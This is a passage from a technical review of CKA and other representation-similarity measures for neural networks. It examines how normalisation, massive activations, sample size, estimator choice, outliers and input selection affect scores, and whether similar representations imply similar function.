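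Small changes to the gains have little effect on CKA. If both models receive the same input, with uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance, and fine-tuning changes each gain at random by about 5%, CKA between the outputs is about 0.995. If fine-tuning multiplies all gains by the same number, CKA is exactly 1.

Measurements of large language models suggest that post-training changes to normalisation gains are small but rarely zero. *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a cosine similarity of 1 between the gains of base and post-trained models, and concludes that training only rescaled them uniformly. The measurement doesn't establish this, because independent changes of 1% to equal gains would give a cosine of 0.99995, which also rounds to 1. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) found that post-training changed about 98% of all parameters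 in versions of Qwen3-14B, but only 55% of those in normalisation layers. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) found that post-training changed all 291 weight tensors in Llama-3.1-8B, including the gains.

ValizadehAslani and Liang (2024), in *LayerNorm*, fully fine-tuned BERT-large on eight language tasks and measured the average absolute change per parameter in each component. For most tasks, the LayerNorm at the end of each layer changed most. This measure favours normalisation layers, because their gains are usually near 1 while individual weights in other components are only a few hundredths. But training the LayerNorm parameters alone, 0.015% of the model, also worked well. Accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence implies another, was 82.9%, against 85.6% for full fine-tuning. On RTE, a smaller test of the same kind, it was 74.0% against 76.5%.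 Training an equal number of randomly chosen parameters gave only 60.7% on RTE. In a post-norm model such as BERT, the LayerNorm gains act directly on the state that the next layer receives.

Direct evidence is missing on whether normalised outputs match between base and fine-tuned models. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* compares the hidden states of base and fine-tuned models at each layer. Lee and colleagues recorded the normalised inputs of attention and MLP modules in six pairs of base and reasoning-trained models, but computed CKA only between places within the same model. The claim that normalised outputs match closely is therefore inferred from the size of the gain changes and the similarity of the streams.

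Normalising the residual streams before comparing them can raise or lower CKA. If fine-tuning changes only the lengths of some tokens' vectors, normalising removes the difference, and CKA rises to 1. If one token with a very long vector keeps CKA high, normalising exposes the differences among the other tokens, and CKA falls.

A high score at a normalisation layer comes mostly from the layer's input, so it is a poor measure of the layer's importance. ValizadehAslani and Liang cite an earlier experiment in which disabling just 24 LayerNorm parameters in RoBERTa nearly quadrupled its loss. Those parameters would be just as necessary if they were identical in two models and the outputs had a CKA of 1.

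### How one direction takes over the score

CKA weights directions by their variance, so a single direction can dominate it. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, describe the extreme case. As the first principal component's share of the variance approaches 1 in both layers,

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) \to \langle u_X^1, u_Y^1 \rangle^2$$

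Here $u_X^1$ lists the inputs' positions along the first component of $X$, scaled to unit length, and $u_Y^1$ does the same for $Y$. The score then shows only whether both layers order and space the inputs the same way along one direction.

Nguyen and colleagues used this result to explain the bright squares in the heat maps of large image classifiers. In very deep or wide ResNets, many consecutive layers had a CKA near 1 with each other and shared nearly the same dominant first component. A small group of images with activation vectors far longer than the median produced this component. These images looked alike, with blue backgrounds for one network and white backgrounds for another trained from a different random start.

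When the researchers left out the 10% of images with the largest values on the first component, the squares disappeared in all three networks they examined. In one network, leaving out 1% was enough. They did not alter the networks, so the squares reflected how the layers represented a small part of the test set.

The result also explains why the squares were bright within each network but dark between networks with different random starts, since each network had its own group of dominant images. A low CKA between two networks in such a block therefore doesn't show that they represent ordinary images differently.

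The squares were particularly clear with the linear kernel and weaker with the cosine and RBF kernels, though all three detected the dominant images. Nguyen and colleagues also trained networks with a penalty on the first component. This removed the squares without harming accuracy on new images, so that component was not necessary for good performance.

### Massive activations in language models

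In language models, the dominant direction usually comes from a token rather than a whole input. Many models place a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token in front of every text. A few coordinates of this token's vector can become thousands of times larger than typical values. Researchers call these large values massive activations. The same token often receives most of the attention from later tokens, although it carries no information about the text. It is then called an attention sink. Attention heads that focus on it add almost nothing to the residual stream.

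Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove that one long token forces a dominant direction. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's vector $x_0$, and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Let $\alpha$ be the average squared cosine between $x_0$ and the other vectors, weighted by their squared lengths. Projecting all the tokens onto the direction of $x_0$ gives a total squared length of $M + \alpha R$. The largest singular value $\sigma_1$ of the activation matrix comes from the best possible direction, so it satisfies

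$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R$$

With $c = M/R$, the leading direction's share of the total squared length is at least $(c + \alpha)/(c + 1)$. If one token is 300 times longer than each of 1,000 others, $c = 300^2/1{,}000 = 90$, so the share is at least 98.9% even if the other tokens are perpendicular to it ($\alpha = 0$).

The theorem applies to the uncentred activations of one text, but it has nearly the same consequence for CKA with tokens as rows. If one row in a hundred is a start token, centring removes only about 1% of the variance that these tokens create. CKA between two layers that both contain the massive activation will be close to 1, mainly because both layers separate start tokens from all other tokens.

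Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured the effect in six models, including Llama 3 8B and Pythia 6.9B, on 7,500 school mathematics problems. The length of the start token's vector jumped by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, usually within the first six layers. At the same depth, the entropy of the singular values fell below 0.5 bits, so almost all the squared length lay along one direction. The effect faded over roughly the last 15% of the layers, mostly because the other tokens' vectors grew longer. A within-model heat map based on tokens should therefore show a bright square in the middle layers.

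When the first MLP's contribution to the start token was deleted in Llama 3 8B, the entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02, and the attention sinks disappeared. The long vector therefore causes both the low entropy and the sinks. But the low entropy doesn't show that the *other* tokens are compressed, since the theorem leaves them almost unconstrained when $\alpha$ is small. In the same paper, classifiers trained on middle-layer activations performed best, so these layers retain useful differences between texts.

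When each row is the average of a text's token vectors, the start token's effect depends on the lengths of the texts. Its vector is the same in every text, but averaging divides it by the number of tokens. If its norm is 300 and ordinary token vectors have norm 1, it contributes 1.17 to the average of a 256-token text and 0.59 to that of a 512-token text. Two rows may then differ mainly because their texts differ in length. If all texts have the same number of tokens, the contribution is constant, and centring removes it.

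The CLS vector entering the first layer of BERT-style models is likewise the same for every text, so centring reduces it to zero and the CKA formula is strictly 0/0. *Layer-wise LoRA fine-tuning* (2026), which uses CKA between a layer's input and output to choose which layers to train, obtained a score near 0 for the first layer and so rated it as highly important. Including or excluding the first layer from the chosen layers when training RoBERTa changed performance by less than 0.2 percentage points on average, and the paper excluded it.

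Massive activations can also make late layers appear to change most during fine-tuning, which is the usual finding. Suppose a base model and its fine-tuned version have the same very long activation vector for the start token, and the other 999 tokens alone would give a CKA of 0.7 at every depth. If those 999 tokens vary equally along 50 directions, the combined score rounds to 1.00 where the start token's vector is 300 times longer than the others. It falls to 0.71 in the last layers, where the ratio drops to 5, even though fine-tuning changed the ordinary tokens equally throughout. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* reports a late drop in token-level scores with the shape this effect would produce. The effect can't explain every late change, because some studies find one using only the last token of each text.

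Dropping the first token does not always solve the problem. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) found attention sinks at other tokens in some language models, and post-training amplified their effects. In a comparison of base and fine-tuned models, a change in these few tokens could therefore look like a change in the whole layer.

### Growth of the residual stream with depth

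Pre-norm models have a second, more gradual source of high similarity. A module receives a normalised vector, so the size of its output doesn't depend on how long the residual stream has become. With equal, uncorrelated updates, the stream's length grows as $\sqrt{l}$. *ShortGPT* (2024) uses this growth, which earlier work proved for untrained pre-norm transformers, to explain why a deep layer's input and output are so similar:

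$$\cos(h_{l-1}, h_l) \approx \frac{\|h_{l-1}\|}{\|h_l\|} \approx \sqrt{\frac{l-1}{l}}$$

If we ignore the embedding, the cosine is 0.71 for layer 2 and 0.98 for layer 32. The squared cosine for layer $l$ is $(l-1)/l$, which is also the CKA between neighbouring layers when their updates are equal and uncorrelated.

*Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) ran a million tokens of Wikipedia text through several trained models and found that the vectors' length also increased with depth in GPT-J 6B, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B.

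Growth also makes the updates from deep layers less sensitive to their input. If the stream is twice as long, the same small change to it alters the normalised vector half as much, so the layer's update changes half as much. As the stream grows, the derivative of the layer's output with respect to its input approaches the identity matrix, so small changes pass through almost unaltered. Gahtan and colleagues credit this finding to Sun and colleagues, who named it the "curse of depth" in 2025. A deep layer could still add a large vector, but that vector would hardly depend on small changes in the layer's input.

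Normalising the streams before computing CKA does not correct for this growth, because growth that all tokens share already has no effect on CKA, and the normalised streams still point in nearly the same directions.

### Controls in sixteen models

Gahtan and colleagues repeated their measurements of effective depth with several controls for very large activations. Effective depth is the reciprocal of the average CKA in a within-model heat map, so one can calculate that average from their results:

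| Model | Longest first token, relative to others | No control | Second token only | Equal token lengths | Largest component removed | Three largest removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 310× | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 11× | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 1.5× | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.4× | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

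The "no control" column averages all tokens of each passage. The next column uses only the second token, so the two columns differ by much more than whether the first token is included. Equalising lengths means dividing each token's activation vector by its length before averaging. The last two columns remove the largest principal components of each layer's activation matrix.

Every control raised the average similarity in Llama and Gemma. Large activations had made their layers look less alike, probably because these activations dominate at some depths but not others. Layers where they dominate resemble one another but differ from the rest. In all sixteen models, including Gemma, average similarity exceeded what equal, uncorrelated updates would produce, both with equal token lengths and with the largest component removed.

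The results fit a first-token effect better in Llama than in Gemma. In a 500-token passage, a first-token vector 310 times longer than the others adds 0.6 typical token lengths to the average, while one 11 times longer adds only 0.02. Unequal lengths among Gemma's other tokens may have contributed, since equalising all lengths raised its average from 0.44 to 0.78.

In OLMo, the first token's vector is hardly longer than the others, and equalising lengths changes nothing. Removing the largest component still lowers the average score from 0.88 to 0.81, so this control removes structure that the layers share. Using only the second token lowers Qwen's average to 0.62, so the result of this control depends heavily on which token is chosen.

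### Removing normalisation from trained models

Gemma 3 normalises each module's output before adding it to the residual stream. It also normalises the queries and keys, the vectors that determine which tokens attention reads. Gahtan and colleagues also removed these normalisation layers from Gemma itself, replacing them with identity functions without retraining the model.

In Gemma-3-12B, removing normalisation from the module outputs raised the average CKA from 0.44 to 0.97. Removing it only from the queries and keys lowered the average to 0.35, and removing it from both places gave 0.95. The 4-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions changed in the same directions. The output normalisers are therefore necessary for the unusually low similarity, while the query and key normalisers make it less extreme. But these are large changes to a trained network, and the similarity scores don't show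 whether the altered models could still predict text.

The architecture alone does not produce the anomaly. Gemma-3-4B with random weights had highly similar layers, and its first token's activations were no larger than those of the other tokens. Gemma models with 270 million parameters, trained briefly from scratch, did not show the anomaly either. It may require larger models or much longer training.

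A researcher at Apollo Research retrained GPT-2 small while removing its normalisation, which gives better evidence about function. The researcher used a fixed average in place of the standard deviation that LayerNorm computes for each token. The first token and the end-of-text tokens initially kept a separate average because their vectors were longer. The researcher removed one group of LayerNorms at a time and continued training after each removal. The loss typically jumped from 3.0 to 3.5, sometimes to about 5, and recovered within 10 to 100 training steps.

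| Test | Original GPT-2 | Further trained, with LayerNorm | Further trained, without LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on OpenWebText | 3.095 | 2.989 | 3.014 |
| Loss on The Pile | 2.856 | 2.880 | 2.926 |
| Accuracy on HellaSwag | 29.56% | 29.82% | 29.54% |

The middle column is the fair comparison, because both of these models received the same amount of extra training. The model without LayerNorm had a slightly higher loss on both collections of text. The HellaSwag scores add little to this comparison, since random guessing among the four options would score 25%.

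In the final model, the first token's vector was no longer unusually long. Token-level CKA with the original GPT-2 could therefore be low in the middle layers even though the two models predict text almost equally well, but the experiment did not measure CKA. It shows that GPT-2 can learn to work without per-token normalisation and without the long first-token vector. The jumps in loss show that the model relied on normalisation until training adapted the other weights.

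### Choosing a control

The right control depends on what dominates the score. Checking the lengths of the token vectors and each input's position on the first principal component is usually enough to identify it.

| What dominates | Control | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| A very long first token | Exclude it before averaging or stacking tokens | Leaves other sinks and end-of-text tokens |
| Long tokens at several positions | Divide each token by its length before averaging | Also removes real changes in length |
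| A few unusual inputs | Leave them out and recompute the score | The result no longer covers those inputs |
| One direction across many inputs | Remove the first principal component | May remove what the comparison is about |
| A few coordinates with large gains | Compare activations before and after the gain | Later modules do receive the reweighted version |
| A stream much larger than each update | Compare updates | Very small updates can look important |

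In a comparison of a base and a fine-tuned model, the control should remove the same kind of information from both. Dropping each model's first component can remove a direction related to text length from one and a direction related to the task from the other. Plotting the inputs along both components shows whether this has happened.

A dominant direction is worth keeping if it separates inputs in a way that matters for the question. In a sentiment classifier, the first component may separate positive from negative reviews, and removing it would discard the distinction that fine-tuning was meant to teach. One check is whether the direction spreads many inputs by label, language or topic, or mainly separates a few large-norm tokens from the rest.

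A direction can affect how a model works even if it carries no information about the text. In Llama 3 8B, keeping the start token's vector at an ordinary length removed the model's attention sinks. Researchers can leave this token out when studying how two models arrange texts, but should keep it and report its similarity separately when studying whether fine-tuning changed the models' attention.

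## How do the choice of data and the estimator change the score?

Two unrelated layers can have a CKA of about 0.9 if the sample contains few inputs and the layers have many coordinates. A debiased estimator removes most of this error, but it doesn't correct for a few extreme inputs, which can push CKA close to 0 between layers that are otherwise identical. It also doesn't help if the sample leaves out the inputs on which two models differ.

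### Small samples raise the score

Suppose the activations of two layers on $n$ inputs are independent Gaussian noise, with $d$ coordinates of variance 1 in each layer. The diagonal entries of each Gram matrix are then about $d$, and the off-diagonal entries have mean 0 and variance $d$.

When we multiply the two Gram matrices entry by entry, the off-diagonal products have random signs and roughly cancel. The $n$ diagonal products are all positive and add up to about $nd^2$. When we multiply a Gram matrix by itself, the diagonal contributes $n(d^2 + 2d)$ and the other entries contribute $n(n-1)d$, for a total of $nd(n + d + 1)$. Ignoring the small effect of centring, the CKA of two unrelated layers is therefore

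$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{nd^2}{nd(n + d + 1)} = \frac{d}{n + d + 1}$$

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give a version for layers of different widths $p$ and $q$:

$$\text{CKA} \approx \sqrt{\frac{p}{n + p + 1} \cdot \frac{q}{n + q + 1}}$$

Real activations have a smaller bias because most of their variance lies in a few directions. The same calculation works for them if we replace $d$ with the effective number of dimensions $r$ defined earlier, as it would be in a very large sample. These are the scores that two unrelated layers would get:

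| | 500 inputs | 1,000 inputs | 10,000 inputs | 100,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 equally strong directions | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| 1,024 equally strong directions | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 4,096 coordinates, $r = 100$ | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 4,096 coordinates, $r = 20$ | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The bias also raises the score of related layers. If two layers have the same effective dimension, a true CKA of $\rho$ and a chance score of $b$, the measured score is about $\rho + (1 - \rho)b$. A true value of 0.6 becomes 0.96 when $b$ is 0.89, so a small sample can hide a large change. With the 290 texts Billa used, unrelated layers with an effective dimension of 100 would score 0.26 under the standard estimator.

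Gröger and colleagues point out that models of different sizes are hard to compare because, on a fixed set of inputs, wider models can look more alike just by having more coordinates. With $k$ neighbours and $n$ inputs, nearest-neighbour overlap has a chance score of $k/(n-1)$, which doesn't depend on width. For ten neighbours and 1,000 inputs, it is about 0.01.

### Removing the diagonal

Since the bias comes from the diagonals, the debiased estimator leaves them out. Let $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ be the uncentred Gram matrices with zeros on the diagonal. The estimator of HSIC is then

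$$\text{HSIC}_u = \frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\text{tr}(\tilde K \tilde L) + \frac{(\mathbf{1}^\top \tilde K \mathbf{1})(\mathbf{1}^\top \tilde L \mathbf{1})}{(n-1)(n-2)} - \frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf{1}^\top \tilde K \tilde L \mathbf{1}\right]$$

The last two terms do the centring. Using this estimator for all three HSIC values in the CKA formula gives debiased CKA, which is close to 0 for unrelated layers and can be slightly negative. Each HSIC estimate is unbiased, but their ratio still has a small bias.

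Murphy and colleagues compared a random 1,024 × 1,024 matrix with other random matrices that had 1,024 rows and between 10 and 250,000 columns. By the formula above, standard CKA should rise from 0.07 to 0.71 over this range. Debiased CKA stayed near 0 throughout.

They then compared the layers of two image-recognition networks with brain recordings of people looking at the same pictures. For functional MRI, with 720 pictures, shuffling the recordings so that they no longer matched the pictures lowered standard CKA only slightly. For magnetoencephalography, shuffling made no difference. Debiased CKA was near 0 for all shuffled data and positive only for correctly matched MRI data. It also recovered a pattern known from earlier work, in which early visual areas resemble early network layers and later areas resemble later layers.

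Murphy and colleagues suggest that standard CKA responds partly to a general pattern in brain data, because shuffled recordings scored differently from random numbers. Effective dimension may be enough to explain this difference. Real recordings have fewer effective dimensions than noise of the same shape, and shuffling preserves effective dimension, so their chance score should be lower.

Debiased CKA can be too low when researchers record only some of a layer's coordinates. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that it then shrinks by a factor of about

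$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\left(1 + \frac{r_X - 1}{q_X}\right)\left(1 + \frac{r_Y - 1}{q_Y}\right)}}$$

where $q_X$ and $q_Y$ are the numbers of recorded coordinates. This is a serious problem in neuroscience, where electrodes reach only a small fraction of the neurons. In language models, it matters only if a researcher keeps a random subset of coordinates to save memory. If two layers have an effective dimension of 50 and the researcher keeps 256 separately chosen coordinates from each, perfect agreement would score about 0.84.

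### Different scores under one name

Cloos and colleagues report that their twelve versions of CKA differ partly because they use three different estimators of HSIC. These are the standard estimator, the debiased estimator, and one used in some code that centres the Gram matrices and then uses only their off-diagonal entries. Each codebase offers only a few of the twelve versions, so two papers often have no version in common.

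The formulas give the following values for two pairs of layers. One pair is unrelated Gaussian noise with 4,096 coordinates and 500 inputs. The other is the earlier four-input example, in which the layers share their large feature but not their small one.

| Version | Unrelated layers | Four-input example |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, standard | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Linear, off-diagonal entries after centring | 0.02 | 0.98 |
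| Linear, debiased | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| RBF, $\sigma$ = median distance | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| RBF, $\sigma$ = 0.2 × median distance | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Arccosine of the standard linear score | 0.47 | 0.16 |

The narrow RBF kernel gives unrelated layers a perfect score because all the inputs are far apart relative to $\sigma$. Both Gram matrices are then almost equal to the identity matrix, and identical matrices have a CKA of 1. The arccosine is a distance, so lower values mean greater similarity.

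### What counts as a high score

A permutation test estimates the chance score directly, for any measure. The researcher keeps the rows of $X$ in place, shuffles the rows of $Y$, and computes the score again. Shuffling breaks the link between each input's two vectors but leaves each layer's geometry unchanged. After $K$ shuffles, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{shuffled scores} \ge \text{observed score}\}}{K + 1}$$

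With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. Gröger and colleagues also calibrate the score by setting every value below a high quantile of the shuffled scores to 0 and rescaling the rest so that the maximum stays at 1. If that quantile is 0.89, a linear rescaling turns a raw score of 0.95 into 0.55.

If a paper reports the best match among all layer pairs, the test has to account for that search. Two 32-layer models have 1,024 layer pairs, and the highest of 1,024 chance scores will be above their average. Gröger and colleagues therefore recompute the maximum over all pairs after each shuffle.

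The Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that models converge on a shared representation of the world as they grow. When this method was used to re-examine the hypothesis, the trend towards higher CKA between larger vision and language models largely disappeared, but agreement on which inputs are near neighbours remained.

Passing a permutation test is a weak result for two layers of one model, or for a base model and its fine-tuned version. The test checks whether the layers have anything in common, and we already know that these do. With 500 independent inputs, debiased CKA between unrelated layers varies by only about 0.003, so even a score of 0.02 would be significant. A better way to judge whether 0.98 indicates an unusually small change is to compare it with the score between two fine-tuning runs that differ only in their random seed.

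Networks with random weights are a useful baseline for cross-model comparisons, as they were for effective depth. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) compared an image classifier with an untrained network and with one trained on random labels. CKA between the early layers was high in both comparisons, although the three networks had very different filters. A high score between the early layers of two trained networks therefore does not by itself show that they learned the same features.

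### Moving a single input

Davari and colleagues also prove that one input can determine CKA. Take a layer's activations, copy them, and move the vector of one input $\hat x$ further and further away in the copy. CKA between the original and the copy falls towards

$$\frac{1}{n-1} \cdot \frac{\|\hat x\|^2}{\text{mean}\,\|x\|^2} \cdot \sqrt{r}$$

For an input of typical length among 10,000 inputs with an effective dimension of 25, this limit is 0.0005, even though the other 9,999 vectors are the same in both representations. CKA gets close to the limit only if the vector moves very far. If it moves in a direction in which the inputs don't otherwise vary, CKA is still 0.70 after a shift of 45 times the typical vector length, and 0.20 after a shift of 100 times. Ordinary inputs rarely differ that much, but massive activations do.

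Moving a large group of inputs lowers CKA over much shorter distances. In one experiment, Davari and colleagues drew 10,000 points from each of two neighbouring cubes in 1,000 dimensions and shifted one cube. CKA quickly fell below 0.2, although all distances within each cube stayed the same. In another, they moved the representations of one class of images in the last hidden layer of an image classifier, without crossing the boundaries between classes. CKA fell to almost 0, but the same linear classifier labelled over 90% of the images correctly before and after the move.

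These experiments altered the activations by hand. Davari and colleagues also trained a network to produce CKA heat maps of their choice, while a second term in the training objective kept its outputs close to the original ones. The original network had an accuracy of 85.9%, compared with 85.5% for a version with high CKA between all layers and 85.4% for one with low CKA between all layers. Versions with heat maps shaped like a Christmas tree, a carrot and a sword reached 85.5% to 85.7%. In the version with high CKA between all layers, training had moved part of one image class far away from the rest, much as in the theorem.

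Ordinary training doesn't optimize for such heat maps, and Davari and colleagues note that many applications may never encounter these transformations. Although their results don't show that typical CKA scores are wrong, they show that a heat map is weak evidence about a network whose training history is unknown, as is common with downloaded models.

### Measures that resist outliers

*Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (Soares, Gawade and colleagues, 2026) proposes two measures that limit the influence of extreme inputs by using only the order of distances. The triplet similarity index (TSI) is the share of triplets for which both layers agree on whether input A is closer to B or to C. The quadruplet similarity index (QSI) is the share of quadruplets for which they agree on whether A and B are closer together than C and D. Without ties, both average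 0.5 for independent representations, whatever the number of inputs or coordinates.

An outlier can change only the comparisons that include it. If 20 of 1,000 inputs move, 94.1% of triplets and 92.2% of quadruplets contain none of them. However far those inputs move, TSI between the original and altered versions therefore can't fall below 0.941, and QSI can't fall below 0.922.

Soares and colleagues tested this by displacing 2% of the points in two datasets, one of 1,000 random points and one of 10,000 activation vectors from a vision transformer. As the displacement grew, TSI and QSI stayed close to these bounds, while CKA and neighbour overlap fell to nearly 0. The drop in neighbour overlap is surprising because this measure ignores distant points. Soares and colleagues attribute it to their use of inner products to find neighbours, since a very long vector can have a large inner product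 with many others. Their result is therefore not a fair test of neighbour overlap based on Euclidean distance.

TSI and QSI are also practical for large datasets. About 18,400 random triplets are enough to estimate TSI to within 0.01 with 95% probability, however many inputs there are.

But because of the same bound, TSI can miss a real change. If fine-tuning completely rearranges how a model represents 2% of the inputs, such as requests that it now refuses, TSI still can't fall below about 0.94. These outliers may be what the researcher is looking for. It is safer to compare CKA with TSI and check which inputs cause any difference than to rely on either alone.

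### Choosing the inputs

CKA can also stay high when a representation changes only on rare inputs. Suppose fine-tuning replaces a model's representation of task prompts with an unrelated one and changes nothing else. If task prompts make up a share $p$ of the sample and their vectors keep their typical length, CKA between the base and fine-tuned models is about $(1-p)^2$. With 1% task prompts it is 0.98, and with only task prompts it is close to 0. Wolfram and Schein found late-layer differences on instruction prompts but not on web text, which fits this pattern. Computing separate scores for ordinary text and task prompts would reveal such a change.

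Using every token as a row creates another problem because tokens from the same text are not independent. In an extreme case, 100 texts have 100 tokens each, and all tokens in a text have the same vector. The matrix then has 10,000 rows, but only 100 distinct ones. For unrelated layers with an effective dimension of 50, standard CKA is 0.33, compared with 0.005 for 10,000 independent rows. Debiasing hardly helps because it removes each token's product with itself but keeps its products with the 99 other tokens from the same text.

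A permutation test that shuffles individual tokens would also fail here, because it breaks up the texts and so produces a chance score that is far too low. Averaging each text into one row, or sampling one token per text, avoids both problems.

The inputs' own similarities can also raise the score. If two pictures are nearly identical, most networks will give them similar activations, at least in early layers. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, found a CKA of 0.99 between the first layers of two image networks with randomised weights. Between a pretrained network and its fine-tuned version, it was only 0.95. Their remedy is to compute a Gram matrix $K_0$ from the raw inputs and subtract the part of each layer's Gram matrix that it predicts:

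$$K' = K - \hat\alpha K_0, \qquad \hat\alpha = \frac{\langle K, K_0 \rangle}{\langle K_0, K_0 \rangle}$$

They then remove any negative eigenvalues, rescale the matrix and compute CKA as usual. The score fell to 0.43 for the random networks and to 0.72 for the pretrained and fine-tuned pair, which reversed their order. This demonstration used 20 images and the standard estimator, so small-sample bias may also have contributed to the 0.99.

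In a larger test, Cui and colleagues used the full test set of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, to check how often they could distinguish pairs of trained networks from pairs of random ones. Averaged over the network's blocks, the share of trained pairs they could identify rose from 24% with one version of the score to 50% with the other, but neither version worked in the later blocks.

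They also fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual encoder, on English, Spanish, Polish and Russian data. They expected it to change more for languages less similar to English, which dominates its pretraining data. The rank correlation between CKA with the pretrained model and similarity to English was −0.23 before the correction and 0.72 after it, a large improvement but based on only four languages. When they used CKA to predict which image classifiers would have similar accuracy on corrupted pictures, the correction raised the correlation only from 0.139 to 0.145.

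Cui and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for comparisons across different kinds of data. They expect it to lead to much the same conclusions as ordinary CKA on a single dataset. The correction can also remove too much, because some of the input structure that a model keeps may be useful.

Two models' similarity score may differ from one dataset to another. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2025) computed linear CKA between all pairs of 64 vision models on 23 image datasets. The pairs' scores on one dataset had an average correlation of 0.76 with their scores on another. The ranking of pairs was therefore fairly stable, but the scores themselves varied, most of all for pairs with middling average scores.

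Consistency was highest among self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, and lowest between classifiers trained on labels and models trained on captions. Rankings from medical scans and aircraft photographs agreed poorly with those from most other datasets. Ciernik and colleagues studied one representation per vision model, so their figures may not apply to the layers of language models. They found that a diverse sample of 10,000 images was enough to estimate linear CKA accurately for a dataset the size of ImageNet, which has over a million. More images of the same kind would therefore barely improve the estimate, but images from another domain could change which models look alike.

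## Does similar representation mean similar function?

A similarity score alone does not establish whether two layers function similarly. Two networks can compute the same function with a CKA near 0, and a layer can lose much of what a classifier needs while its CKA with the original hardly falls. A perfect score guarantees that two layers hold the same information about the sampled inputs, but a CKA of 0.98 does not. In experiments, CKA tracks differences in accuracy well for some sets of models and hardly at all for others.

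### Same function, different representation

*Contravariance Theory* proves with a small construction that CKA can approach 0 between networks that compute the same function. Suppose a layer computes two uncorrelated features of equal variance, $g_1$ and $g_2$. The next layer applies a nonlinear function $\varphi$ to each and adds up the results with weight vectors $v_1$ and $v_2$:

$$F = v_1\varphi(g_1) + v_2\varphi(g_2)$$

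Network A holds $M$ copies of $g_1$ and one copy of $g_2$. It gives each copy of $g_1$ the weight $v_1/M$, so the copies together contribute what the single feature did. Network B holds one copy of $g_1$ and $M$ copies of $g_2$, each with the weight $v_2/M$. Both networks compute $F$ exactly. But if $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are the centred Gram matrices of the two single features, network A's Gram matrix is $MQ_1 + Q_2$ and network B's is $Q_1 + MQ_2$. Their CKA is therefore

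$$\text{CKA} = \frac{2M}{M^2 + 1}$$

This is 0.80 for two copies, 0.20 for ten and 0.02 for a hundred.

Rescaling has the same effect. In a network that uses ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and keeps positive ones, we can multiply a feature by a positive number $c$ and divide its outgoing weights by $c$ without changing the output. This multiplies the feature's Gram matrix by $c^2$. If we multiply $g_1$ by 3.2 in one network and $g_2$ by 3.2 in the other, CKA is again about 0.20.

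One can restore agreement by counting each distinct feature once, at a standard scale, before computing the Gram matrices. Both networks in the example then have the Gram matrix $Q_1 + Q_2$, so their CKA is 1. *Contravariance Theory* proves more generally that the corrected CKA is 1 if a linear map carries one network's activations exactly onto the other's at each of two adjacent layers and the task uses every feature's nonlinearity. The corrected CKA approaches 1 as the errors of the linear maps shrink.

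The correction requires knowing which features are copies of one another. This is easy in the construction but hard in a trained transformer. The theory also relies on individual features that are identified only inside the attention modules and MLPs, whereas most layer comparisons use the residual stream.

Linear regression is a simpler check. It can predict network A's activations perfectly from network B's, and vice versa, so a low CKA combined with good linear prediction in both directions suggests that two layers share features but weight them differently. Researchers have to measure the prediction on new inputs, because a regression with more coordinates than inputs can fit the original data perfectly even if the layers are unrelated.

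Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a hundred exact copies of one feature, so these numbers can't be used to predict CKA scores in trained models. But they show that a low CKA alone doesn't prove that two layers do different things.

### Similar representation, different function

If two models give different outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless their output layers account for the whole difference (Klabunde et al., 2023). A similarity measure may still miss the difference in representations.

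In the earlier four-input example, replacing the small feature left CKA at 81/82. Suppose a later layer outputs "yes" whenever the small feature is positive. It outputs "yes" for inputs A and C before the replacement and for A and D after it, so its outputs differ on half the inputs, as often as unrelated yes-or-no outputs would. A later layer can use a low-variance feature as easily as a high-variance one by giving it a larger weight, and CKA doesn't take these weights into account.

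The answers can change even when CKA is exactly 1. Reversing the sign of the small feature for every input reverses all four answers, but CKA stays at 1 because this change is a reflection, which doesn't affect it. A newly trained output layer could correct the answers because the reflection preserves the information, whereas no linear output layer could recover the original answers after the replacement.

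Ding and colleagues also trained a new linear classifier, known as a probe, to tell positive from negative film reviews using the components that remained after they deleted others from BERT's last layer. CKA showed more than the usual difference between random seeds only once 97% of components were gone, when the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63% (guessing would give 50%). Procrustes distance reached the same threshold when accuracy was 70%, and PWCCA when it was 75%. The low-variance directions of a real transformer therefore hold information that a classifier can use, and CKA changes little when that information is lost.

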